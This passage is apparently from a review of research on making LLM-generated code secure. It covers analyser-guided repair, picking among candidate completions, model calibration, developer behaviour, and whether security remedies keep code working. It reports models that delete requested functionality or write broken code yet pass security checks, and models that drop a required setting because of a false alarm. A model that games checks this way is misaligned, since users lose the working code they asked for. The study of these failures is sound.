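Steering used far fewer tokens than the other methods but was not faster than FDSP, because the software had to stop and scan after every line. Self-Refine did nearly as well without any analyser, so much of the improvement may come from having the model review its code again.

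Weaker models often broke the program. With steering, the share of Qwen2.5-72B's RiskyPy programs that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. The models differed most on alerts about `eval`, because removing it usually means restructuring the program. Across the three benchmarks, DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

#### When the alert is wrong

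A model may act on a false alarm that a developer could ignore. The BaxBench tasks require a server to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep warns against the setting that allows this. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to follow the analyser's advice only if it did not conflict with the task. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically left the server running but unreachable.

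With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications that could be exploited fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked and were secure also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. Exploits fail against a disconnected server, so the first drop does not by itself show better security. Lunghi and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before a model receives them.

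#### When the repair is incomplete

A repair can also pass the scanner without making the program safe. Rashidi gave open-weight models 21 short vulnerable programs and asked them to fix the flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it removed the insecure pattern and added the expected defence. Of 131 repairs, 77% succeeded. Another 16%, about two-thirds of the failures, removed the insecure pattern but did not add the defence.

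For example, a model might remove MD5, an outdated hash function, from code that stores passwords, but store them as plain text instead. A scanner that searches for MD5 would report the problem as fixed. But the 16% may be too high, because Rashidi's test recognises defences by their text and would miss a sound defence that it didn't expect.

The models did best when they could replace one call with another, fixing 27 of 28 queries that were open to SQL injection. They did worst when they had to add a check missing from the original program. They fixed two of seven path traversal flaws in Python and none of three open redirects, in which a site forwards visitors to an address an attacker has chosen. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that missing checks are harder to repair, just as they are harder for analysers to find.

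### Review capacity

Human reviewers have to catch whatever the automatic checks miss, and the amount of code is growing. According to Checkmarx, Google says that AI now generates roughly 75% of its new code and that engineers review it. If a team's tools double the number of proposed changes and the team adds no reviewers, each change gets half as much attention.

Checking alerts takes up the same limited time. If each alert takes five minutes to judge, the 247 alerts per 1,000 suggestions in the Code Shield example would take about 21 hours, with less than an hour spent on false alarms. At the rates from RiskyPy, the same number of suggestions would produce 884 alerts and take 74 hours, including 50 hours spent on secure code. Reviewers who find that most alerts are wrong are likely to start dismissing correct ones too.

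People also disagree about what counts as secure, so without a written standard, whether a change passes can depend on who reviews it. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to judge the same 50 programs, and the engineers agreed on only 33. The same engineer was stricter in 15 of the 17 disagreements, so a written standard might have resolved many of them.

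A team can save review time by turning reviewers' knowledge of the business into automated tests. For the invoice page, the test would log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and fail if the page showed it. Someone who knows the shop's policy has to write the test, but CI can then run it on every later change, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

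## Does offering several candidate completions help?

Generating several candidate completions improves security only if at least one is secure and it gets chosen. A tool can show the candidates to a developer, or sample them in the background and let software choose. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, describe an automated method that picked secure code in 74% of the cases where a model had written both secure and insecure working programs, against 54% for a random pick. But such cases were a small minority, because a model's working candidates for a task were usually all secure or all insecure. There is much less evidence on whether developers would pick the secure option from a list.

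### Why five candidates are not five chances

If each candidate is secure with probability p and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n candidates is secure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.55 and five candidates, that is 1 − 0.45⁵, or about 98%.

However, a developer who picked one of the five at random, or always took the first, would still get secure code only 55% of the time, the same as with a single suggestion. Offering five therefore helps only if the choice among them is better than chance.

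The candidates are also not independent, because the same model writes them all from the same prompt. Suppose a model always writes secure code for 55% of tasks and always writes insecure code for the rest. Its average is still 55%, but five candidates include a secure one for only 55% of tasks.

Real models come closer to this extreme than to independence. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, sampled 20 programs for each task in CWEval, the benchmark of single functions. The table shows how often at least one candidate both worked and was secure:

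| Model | One candidate | Five, if independent | Five, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, 7 billion parameters | 32.7% | 86% | 43.0% |
| Qwen coder, 30 billion parameters | 41.6% | 93% | 46.9% |

When nearly all candidates are insecure, even independent draws help little. If each draw has a 5% chance of being secure, five draws include a secure program only 23% of the time, and the other four are usually insecure. SPLASH scores a random secure program above a random insecure one from the same task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues prove that, if the scores are independent, a method with that rate has between about a 27% (0.72⁴) and a 72% chance of picking the one secure program out of five.

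### Copilot's ranked suggestions in 2021

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 incomplete programs and requested up to 25 completions for each from GitHub Copilot, which gave 1,689 valid programs. Copilot ranked its suggestions by a confidence score based on token probabilities. Of the top-ranked suggestions, 39.33% were vulnerable, compared with 40.73% of all suggestions (the source of the often-quoted 40% figure), so a top ranking was almost no indication that a suggestion was secure.

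Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios in the main set. In 21 of those 24, at least one lower-ranked suggestion was not vulnerable. This looks much more promising than the results from CWEval, but the two are hard to compare. Pearce and colleagues removed duplicates, so a secure version that Copilot rarely wrote counted as much as an insecure one that it wrote repeatedly. They did not test whether the code worked, and they counted unfinished code as non-vulnerable unless it already contained the flaw. In one scenario, only one of 18 suggestions avoided path traversal, so a developer might have had to read the whole list to find it.

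Two suggestions can also differ only slightly. Copilot's third and fourth suggestions for a page that greets a visitor by name were the same, except that the fourth passed the name through `escape` to prevent cross-site scripting.

The study also suggests that candidates resemble each other partly because they follow the pattern of nearby code, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments with agents. For a function that deletes an email address from a database, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable to SQL injection. This fell to 0 of 18 when the researchers added a secure database function to the file, and rose to 17 of 18 when they added a vulnerable one instead. Requesting more candidates will therefore rarely remove a flaw that comes from the context.

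### Choosing with a trained reward model

Yu and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores other models' output, to rank candidates by security. It splits a program into steps at the blank lines and scores each step from −1 to 1 by subtracting the estimated probability that the step is vulnerable from the estimated probability that it is secure. The training labels come mainly from pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, where the steps that the fix changed are labeled vulnerable. Because the reward model scores each step using only the code before it, a tool can also drop an unsafe candidate before the candidate is finished.

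With the 7-billion-parameter generator, the reward model's first choice among 20 candidates worked and was secure in 42.9% of tasks, compared with a baseline of 32.7%. That baseline appears to be the average over all 20 candidates, although Yu and colleagues label it a ranking by probability. To two decimal places it is 32.65%, which matches 777 of the 2,380 programs (20 for each of 119 tasks) but not a whole number of tasks.

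With the smaller generator, a general reward model with no security training reached 38.7%. With the larger generator, the baseline scored 41.6%, the general model 47.9% and the security model 54.6%. For both generators, about half of the security model's gain over the baseline therefore required no security training. The security model's lead over the general one was five tasks with the smaller generator.

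### How SPLASH works

SPLASH requires no training. It uses an existing code model as an auditor and compares how likely that model is to copy a program under two different instructions. For each candidate, the software does the following:

1. It removes the comments, so that a note such as "prevent path traversal" cannot affect the score.
2. It gives the auditor the task and the program, with an instruction to review the code for security vulnerabilities and return it unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The auditor writes nothing. The software supplies the program itself as the reply and records the probability that the auditor assigns to each token.
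3. It repeats the second step with an instruction to review the code for readability and style.
4. It calculates the difference for each token, which Rahman and colleagues call audit pressure:

audit pressure = ln P(token | style review) − ln P(token | security review)

The pressure is positive when the security instruction makes the auditor less likely to copy the token. Subtracting the two values cancels out the effect of tokens that are improbable in any review, such as odd variable names. SPLASH sets negative values to zero, adds up the rest within each statement, and gives each program the score of its highest-scoring statement. It then picks the program with the lowest score.

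In one example, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that evaluates a user's formula with the unsafe call `eval(math_expr)`. Under the style instruction, the auditor gave the token after `eval` a probability of 51%. Under the security instruction, it gave that token less than 1% and gave 74% to `(ast`, the start of a version that parses the input first. This token adds at least ln(0.51 / 0.01), or about 3.9, to the statement's score.

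The score can be converted to a probability by assuming that the auditor would stop copying for either a style reason or a security reason, and that the two are independent. The probability that a security fix begins at a statement with pressure a is then 1 − e^(−a), or about 98% for a pressure of 3.9. These probabilities are only approximate because the assumption fails wherever the pressure is negative.

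This design also handles two problems that affect other measures. The first is that a missing check has no tokens of its own. The auditor would insert the check before the next line, so the pressure appears there. The second is that small random differences add up over a long program, so a total would count against longer, secure programs, as Melo and colleagues' preference measure does. Using only the highest statement limits this penalty.

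### What SPLASH achieved

Rahman and colleagues used 899 tasks, most of them in Python, with both functional and security tests, and code from 12 main generators. The results below cover the 11 open generators, with six candidates per task. They discarded programs that failed the functional tests, then kept only groups with at least one secure and one insecure program.

| Method of choosing | Secure picks |
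|---|---|
| Audit pressure, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as auditor | 74.3% |
| The same auditor, asked whether the code is vulnerable | 74.2% |
| Audit pressure, with each generator auditing its own code | 67.5% |
| Lowest uncertainty of the generator | 64.7% |
| Fewest relevant warnings from static analysers | 55.7% |
| Random | 54.0% |

A breakdown by generator, covering all 1,305 such groups, gives 60% for uncertainty and 53% for random picks, so SPLASH's lead over uncertainty is between 10 and 14 points. SPLASH's gain over random picks was almost as large on the 30% of tasks held out during the method's design.

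In the second row, a plain yes-or-no question to the same model worked as well as SPLASH and took half as many passes through the model. Comparing two instructions, as SPLASH does, therefore seems to add nothing to the choice of completion. SPLASH's advantage is that it also points to a line. In 4,091 insecure programs, the highest-scoring statement was the vulnerable one 58% of the time, compared with 9% for a random order. Static analysers helped to label those statements, so the test leaves out flaws that analysers cannot locate. On 808 pairs with a known fix, which avoid this problem, SPLASH identified the changed line in 77%, compared with 27% at random.

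On a smaller sample of 120 groups, SPLASH picked a secure candidate 76.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.0%, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding the vulnerable statement (70% against 54%). The comparison probably understates how well a frontier model could choose, because GPT-5.6 Sol had to name vulnerable lines in each program rather than compare candidates side by side.

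#### Where the gain runs out

Only 1,305 of the 9,889 combinations of task and generator, or about 13%, offered a real choice. In those cases, SPLASH's 21.6-point advantage over random picks amounts to roughly 280 more secure programs, or just under 3% of all combinations. In most of the others, no selection method could have helped. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other program from the same model for the same task at the same temperature was also insecure.

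Stronger models leave even less room for improvement from choosing among several candidates. On 80 tasks, only 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure, and when one candidate had a flaw, the others for the same task usually did too. About a third of the working programs from two agents built on small Qwen models were insecure. In 25 groups of these agents' programs that contained both secure and insecure candidates, SPLASH chose secure code 19 times, compared with about 14 expected by chance, but 25 groups are too few for a firm conclusion.

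Small models are poor at auditing their own code. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among its own candidate completions, it picked a secure one 50% of the time, below the 56% expected from random choice. The 32-billion-parameter auditor picked a secure one from the same candidates 84% of the time.

SPLASH's scores are also useful only for comparing programs within one task. Some security tests enforce a limit that is not stated in the prompt, and no auditor can tell from the code what that limit should be. Rahman and colleagues tried a single threshold for all tasks. When set to flag 12% of secure programs, it flagged only 32% of insecure ones. The best-scoring candidate may still be insecure, so a tool should not label it as safe.

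### Can low confidence show when alternatives are needed?

Showing alternatives for every completion would slow developers down, so a tool might show them only when the model's confidence is low. This requires confidence scores that are lower for insecure code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested several confidence scores on 36,000 Python programs generated by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next.

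A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the programs to which it gives 80% confidence are in fact secure. To measure the error, the researchers sorted programs into ten bins by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | share secure in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

where n_b is the number of programs in a bin and N is the total. When each model had to state how likely its code was to be secure, the error was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemini, almost all of it from overconfidence.

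Part of this error comes from the study's design. The researchers asked the model to assume that the code worked, but they counted code that did not work as insecure. When they looked only at working programs, the errors were 31% to 39% lower, at 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen and 0.15 for Gemini. The models were still overconfident, but less so than in the headline figures.

Siddiq and colleagues understate how misleading high confidence can be. They write that about 33% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs with a confidence of at least 0.8 were insecure, but their formula divides by all outputs, which makes 33% the share of all outputs that were both confident and insecure. Only about 14% of all outputs were secure, so at least seven in ten of the confident ones must have been insecure or broken.

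Token probabilities were even less useful. At every temperature, at least 96% of the insecure programs from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had a confidence of 0.8 or more. A tool that offered alternatives only below that level would almost never offer them for insecure code.

A different threshold could in principle solve this, because a badly calibrated model can still rank secure programs above insecure ones. If a model gave all its secure programs 95% confidence and all its insecure ones 90%, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 92% would separate them. Rahman and colleagues tested ranking and found that a random insecure program had higher uncertainty than a random secure one only 61% of the time, where 50% is chance. On the CWEval tasks, the figure was 47%.

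The type of task was a better guide to which programs were insecure. A ranking based only on the weakness each task was designed to test placed insecure programs above secure ones 77% of the time. A tool could therefore offer alternatives or run extra checks whenever a request involves something like passwords or file paths, however confident the model is. The tool would have to infer the likely weakness from the request, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

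Siddiq and colleagues also used low confidence to trigger repairs, after correcting the scores for overconfidence. At most 2.4% of the flagged programs became secure. No repair that required replacing an unsafe function succeeded, because the models kept the function and added superficial checks. The researchers recommend using confidence only to decide which code people should review first.

### Would developers choose the secure one?

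The following studies show how people treat suggestions, and most of the results are discouraging. None of the studies tests whether developers pick the secure program from a list of candidates.

In 2022, Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in C, Python and JavaScript. According to *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who were sceptical and wrote precise prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities. The assistant's model is now several generations old, so the rate of flaws is out of date, but users may still be overconfident.

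A list of suggestions can create false confidence. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an observational study of programmers, found that they tended to read the first suggestion closely and skim the rest. Some used the list to judge how confident Copilot was in a pattern, and accepted the first suggestion after seeing that the others called the same method. Such agreement is weak evidence that the code is secure, because when one suggestion is insecure, the others usually are too.

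Looking beyond the first suggestion can help developers find code that works correctly. *GitHub Copilot* (2024) found that the first suggestion was usually but not always the best, and *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites advice to inspect four or five suggestions on common or easy tasks. Developers can run tests to find out which candidate works, but they rarely have tests that show which one is secure.

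Warnings about insecure suggestions help, but not reliably. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, a manipulated assistant suggested the outdated MD5 hash. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines all raised awareness, but 32% of the developers who were notified that the suggestion was insecure still accepted a weak implementation. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident that it was. Offering a list of completions without security labels is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop developers from choosing insecure code.

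The people most likely to look for alternatives may be those who need them least. In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), participants with more security expertise more often explored other solutions and checked whether their code was secure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that none of its participants put security requirements in their first prompt, although they could describe security concerns when asked.

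This resembles the models' failure to apply knowledge they contain, and a reminder helps people too. Yardim and colleagues gave 80 freelancers a password task, and those told to store the passwords securely wrote significantly safer code. The instruction was just as effective when the developers were also told to use an AI tool. A tool that shows several candidates could display a similar reminder beside them.

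It could also make the candidates easier to compare. One programmer in *Grounded Copilot* wanted the tool to highlight how the suggestions differed. For the two greeting pages from 2021, highlighting the differences would have drawn attention to the call to `escape`, but the developer would still have needed to know why the call mattered.

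## Do the gains survive when the code must also work?

The security gains from the best-known methods of 2023 and 2024 often don't survive when the code must also work. When independent researchers required each program to be both functional and secure, several of these methods did worse than the unmodified model. Newer results are more encouraging. A one-sentence security reminder now helps some coding agents write much more secure code with almost no loss of function, and some tools improve both function and security.

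### How broken code earns a good score

A remedy can raise the share of working code that is secure without producing more programs that both work and are secure. This happened when *SoK* tested recursive criticism and improvement (RCI), a prompting technique in which the model criticises its own code and rewrites it. Without RCI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote 101 working functions for 119 tasks, and 72 of them were secure. With RCI, 71 worked and 68 of those were secure. The share of working functions that were secure rose from 71% to 96%, but the number that were both working and secure fell by four because fewer functions worked.

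One task involved encrypting a message with AES in CBC mode, which uses a starting value that an attacker must not be able to predict. The weakness under test was a predictable starting value (CWE-329), and the fix is to generate a new random one for each message. In its RCI rewrite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to AES-GCM, a mode that also detects tampering. Many engineers would choose GCM for a new system, but the task's decryption code is written for CBC and cannot read the result.

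A defence can also reject valid input. One task in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) is to write a function that stores a visitor's language settings in a web header. Given retrieved descriptions of possible weaknesses, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that blocked the line breaks an attacker needs. But the code accepted only a single language, so it rejected ordinary lists such as `en-US, en; q=0.9`. Four of the model's five attempts failed this way.

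Some interventions remove the requested functionality. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, describe a task to create a number of text files, each containing a random digit. DeepSeek-Coder wrote a working function, but under constrained decoding it wrote little more than the imports and the function's first line, which no analyser would flag.

Code can also look secure because the same analyser built the training data and evaluated the results, as CodeQL did for HexaCoder. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that loaded an attacker's data with `pickle`, which can run code hidden in that data. Bandit flagged the program, but CodeQL stopped tracking the data inside an error-handling block and reported nothing. If such a program entered a training set as a secure example, CodeQL would also miss the flaw in any generated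 code that imitated it.

### Four methods on more than 2,000 tasks

Dai and colleagues retested constrained decoding, SVEN's learned prefixes, SafeCoder's fine-tuning and PromSec, which keeps rewriting the prompt until an analyser stops finding flaws. They used two Python benchmarks, BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT+, each with over 1,100 tasks. A program had to pass every unit test and raise no alert from any of three analysers.

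On BigCodeBench, most of the methods lowered this joint score. Constrained decoding clearly raised it for CodeLlama and Mistral, but it had help: the researchers chose its constraints according to the weaknesses that analysers had found in the unmodified model's code. PromSec more than halved the score for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Its results for two commercial models come from an earlier version of the study, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025):

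| Model | Working code before PromSec | Working code after | Working and secure before | Working and secure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.8% | 31.7% | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 46.2% | 37.7% | 35.6% |

GPT-4o produced much less working code, but the small fall in its joint score could be due to chance. SecCodePLT+ is a less informative test of the methods because even GPT-4o solved fewer than 9% of the tasks. Only two of the 21 method-model pairs tested on it showed a clearly significant change in secure-pass@1.

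The researchers also gave partial credit to programs that passed only some tests. A secure program that passed half of them scored (e^0.5 − 1) / (e − 1), or about 0.38. Even with this scoring, PromSec lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score on BigCodeBench from 0.44 to 0.38, so all-or-nothing marking does not explain the loss.

To find out why the code broke, Dai and colleagues read the programs DeepSeek-Coder wrote for BigCodeBench that had changed from working but insecure to secure but broken. Deleted code accounted for 60% of these cases with SafeCoder, 68% with constrained decoding, 75% with SVEN and 92% with PromSec. A few programs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated.

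Some methods also added security flaws. Qwen2.5-Coder had written code that safely copied a spreadsheet using a data library. Under constrained decoding, it instead wrote code that built a shell command from the file names, which allows command injection.

The joint scores depend on a debatable definition of a flaw. Dai and colleagues classify the original file-writing function as vulnerable because it creates files in whatever directory the caller names, even though the task requires this. They also criticise CodeQL for accepting a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller, which is also what the task requires. Under such rules, a program may count as secure only if it does less than the user asked. The loss of functionality is firmer evidence because it depends only on the unit tests.

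### How reliable are the judges?

Dai and colleagues also checked a small sample of SVEN's output by hand. The published results cover 42 programs, half of them vulnerable:

| Judge | Vulnerable programs flagged, of 21 | Secure programs wrongly flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed most of the flaws, whereas Llama flagged every program, so its results could not separate vulnerable programs from safe ones. If these error rates are typical, many published security gains were measured with tools that could barely distinguish the two. The sample covers only one method, one model and one set of tasks, and the human labels may be strict in the same way described above.

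Executed tests avoid many of these errors, but they also need to be checked. Wu and colleagues checked for tests that only match text by pasting the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirming that the code still failed the security tests. Test coverage can also be limited. *MACGen (2026)* points out that CWEval focuses on one way of triggering a vulnerability in each task.

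### The claim that analysers overstate security 7 to 21 times

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, retested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose tests check function and security together. All figures are shares of the expected outputs, including those that the model never produced:

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
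| Produced any code | 79.4% | 73.4% | 100% |
| CodeQL found no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Could not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Passed the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| CodeQL's figure divided by the tests' figure | 11.4 | 21.6 | 7.4 |

The claim that analysers overstate security 7 to 21 times comes from the last row. Much of that ratio reflects broken programs rather than flaws that CodeQL missed, because CodeQL checks only security, while the tests also check that the code works.

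The abstract also states that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work. Those percentages are shares of all expected outputs, and the share of "secure" outputs that did not work is probably higher. For SVEN, CodeQL flagged 13.1% of outputs. Even if all of those were broken, another 32.9% of outputs must have been both broken and "secure", which is about half of the 66.3% that CodeQL accepted. The same calculation gives at least 44% for SafeCoder and at least 59% for PromSec.

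The retest does not show whether the methods helped or harmed, because Tessa and colleagues did not run the unmodified models on the joint test. The models are also old (CodeGen for SVEN, CodeLlama-7B for SafeCoder and GPT-3.5-Turbo for PromSec). CodeLlama-7B might have scored about 3% without security training.

Some failures were also easy to repair. In one task, PromSec's code generated a strong encryption key but left out the function the task had named. Any program that called the function would fail, but a developer could add it in a minute.

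Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a program only if it passes the tests and both GPT-4o and two analysers approve it. The values are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These are higher than the pass rates for the tests alone, which would be impossible if every counted program had to pass the tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the values nearly match GPT-4o's approval rates, so they may not include the tests.

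The researchers then reworded the prompts or added misleading comments. On the methods' original security measures, SVEN's score fell by up to 13 points and SafeCoder's by up to 8, while PromSec's rose from 88% to as much as 98%. PromSec's apparent improvement was measured with Bandit, which does not check whether code works. On the joint tests, the share of its programs that both worked and were secure fell from 13.3% to below 5% under both changes.

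### Prompts, training and a harness compared

*SoK* gives the most direct comparison of remedies at different levels. It tested two models on CWEval's 119 functions and BaxBench's 392 web applications. One of the two training methods it tested, PurpCode, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model explicit safety rules. The study used Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, as the harness, which gave the model a file system and a shell.

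| Model and remedy | Functions that work | Functions that work and are secure | Web applications that work | Web applications that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| with a security prompt | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| with RCI | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| with SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| with PurpCode | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
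| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| with a security prompt | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| with RCI | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| with the Codex harness | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

Each model answered each task once per remedy, so small differences mean little. With 119 tasks, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Qwen wrote secure, working functions for two more tasks with the security prompt, one fewer with SafeCoder and 13 fewer with PurpCode. PurpCode's drop came almost entirely from fewer functions working, because the share of working functions that were secure stayed at about 60%.

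The security prompt had a much clearer effect on the security of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's functions. Twenty tasks passed the security test only with the prompt and six passed only without it, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.009). The number of functions that worked did not change significantly.

More specific instructions did not necessarily help. In a separate test, *SoK* gave the models secure-coding rules relevant to each task. Averaged across both benchmarks, the share of working code that was secure rose by 12.4 points, but the share of all generated code that was both working and secure fell by 1.1 points. However, adding named risks to the prompt, as BRACE does, raised joint scores, so the effect of such guidance may depend on how well it fits the task.

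SafeCoder's best result was on web applications, where the number of applications that were both working and secure rose from 15 to 33. An appendix to *SoK* gives the new rate as 4.8% instead of 8.4%, but 33 secure applications out of 67 working ones fits the larger figure. *SoK* attributes the gain to better use of web frameworks, but that can explain only part of it. If the share of working applications that were secure had stayed at 30%, 67 working applications would have included about 20 secure ones, so most of the gain came from greater security among applications that worked.

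An increase from 15 to 33 is unlikely to be due to chance if the tasks are independent. But BaxBench's 392 tasks are 28 application designs, each repeated in 14 programming environments, so they provide weaker evidence than 392 independent tasks would.

The table does not show whether training works better than a harness, because *SoK* tested SafeCoder and PurpCode only on Qwen and the harness only on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a much stronger coding model. The two training methods also do not represent all the others. The table omits localised preference optimisation and ProSec, for instance.

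#### Why the harness helped

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced 109 working, secure functions with the harness and 72 without it. *SoK* attributes the increase to better software construction. The harness let the model create files, run commands and fix code that failed, but the model's weights and security knowledge stayed the same. The model did not receive the results of the benchmark's exploits.

Getting more code to run explains only part of the gain. The number of working functions rose from 101 to 115. If 71% of them had been secure, as before, that would have made 82 secure functions, 27 fewer than the harness produced. Perhaps the model tried unusual inputs while testing and found security problems in the process. The harness's standing instructions and the extra chances to revise may also have helped, but *SoK* did not test these factors separately. A useful control would give the model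 the same instructions and number of revisions without letting it run code.

The harness's benefit for web applications may be larger than the table shows. None of the 28 Ruby applications worked with the harness, although nine worked without it. A complete failure in one language looks more like a set-up problem than a loss of programming ability.

### Newer tests with stronger models

Al Mamun and Uddin tested SecGent, a system designed to protect function as well as security. SecGent finds five likely weaknesses for a task and writes one functional test and one security test. A model then writes the code without access to the tests. If the code fails, the model may try two repairs, and SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test the previous version failed and still passes any test the previous version passed. CWEval's own tests, which are hidden from SecGent, determine the final score.

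The table compares SecGent with other methods on CWEval, with five attempts per task. The open-model figures are averages across four models with 14 to 30 billion parameters.

| Method | Open models: works | Open models: works and is secure | Claude Sonnet 5.5: works | Claude Sonnet 5.5: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 73.0% | 51.7% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| Retrieved weakness descriptions | 69.5% | 61.9% | 89.6% | 86.6% |
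| CodeGuarder, which retrieves vulnerable and fixed code | 60.1% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| AutoGen, with a second model as reviewer | 79.1% | 59.1% | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 79.6% | 71.6% | 92.8% | 92.1% |

CodeGuarder broke enough code to cancel out its security gains for the open models, and it made Sonnet worse. SecGent improved both function and security, so a trade-off between them is not inevitable. Part of its lead comes from better retrieval. SecGent uses a 27-billion-parameter model to suggest five likely weaknesses, and these included the right one for 89% of tasks, compared with 47% for the direct search used by the simpler retrieval method in the table.

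Using tests as feedback can also distort a result. If a tool revises code until the final tests pass, those tests are no longer an independent check on the code. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation (2026)* avoided this by running hidden tests only after the model had stopped. Across 2,705 runs, the model repaired some of the failed programs using feedback from other tests, but no single way of presenting that feedback was always best.

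Sonnet scores so high on CWEval that the benchmark can measure little further progress. Even without help, about 96% of its working functions passed the security tests. Al Mamun and Uddin also ran Sonnet inside Claude Code with a security prompt. SecGent's joint score was 6.2% higher than Claude Code's in relative terms, which puts Claude Code at about 87%. That is about 6 points above Sonnet alone. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini gained 31 points from its harness, but it had more room to improve.

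Wu and colleagues' tasks are much harder. In a second experiment, they added one sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional:

| Agent's model | Works, with reminder | Change in points | Works and is secure, with reminder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | −1.5 | 46.2% | +21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.6% | +0.5 | 38.2% | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% | +2.5 | 37.6% | +15.6 |
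| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% | −3.2 | 19.1% | +1.1 |

The reminder made code from three of the four models much more secure, with almost no effect on whether it worked. The older methods' tendency to delete code therefore does not reliably predict how current agents respond to a security request. Still, every agent failed the joint test on more than half of its attempts. The three models that improved reached joint scores of about 50% for memory safety, file paths and unsafe deserialisation. Their scores stayed close to zero on tasks where the code had to withhold private data or refuse to connect to certain servers.

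## Which level should handle which failure?

Choosing a remedy by the cause of the failure makes most sense when a simple experiment can reveal that cause and the wrong remedy would be expensive. The case for choosing one from a model's probabilities is much weaker, because the result depends largely on the length of the secure code. No published experiment appears to show that choosing between data, model and system remedies by diagnosis works better than applying one remedy to everything. For now, the better default is to run lightweight checks on all code, make common flaws impossible where the tools allow it, and diagnose the flaws that keep coming back.

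### What the matching argument prescribes

The three levels are uncontroversial. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review of quality problems in generated code, divides remedies in much the same way: changes to training data, updates to the model's behaviour, and control or repair of a particular output. Melo and colleagues go further and argue that a model's fluency, preference and confidence on a pair of vulnerable and fixed code samples indicate which level to use. The table groups their eight patterns by remedy. They published the shares for three patterns, and the others follow from their totals.

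| How the secure version compares | Prescribed remedy | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Better on all three measures | None | 8% |
| Preferred but less fluent | Add idiomatic secure examples to the training data | 5–7% |
| Fluent and preferred, but with lower confidence | Fine-tune the model to reduce entropy | At most 2% |
| Fluent and confident, but not preferred | Contrastive training | 60% |
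| Worse on all three measures | Contrastive fine-tuning or similar retraining | 14% |
| Better on fluency alone or confidence alone | Retraining, plus several completions (fluency) or linting and editor warnings (confidence) | 10% |

No level in this scheme is specific to confidence. Melo and colleagues describe linting, CI checks and multiple completions as a backstop for any model that still defaults to insecure code.

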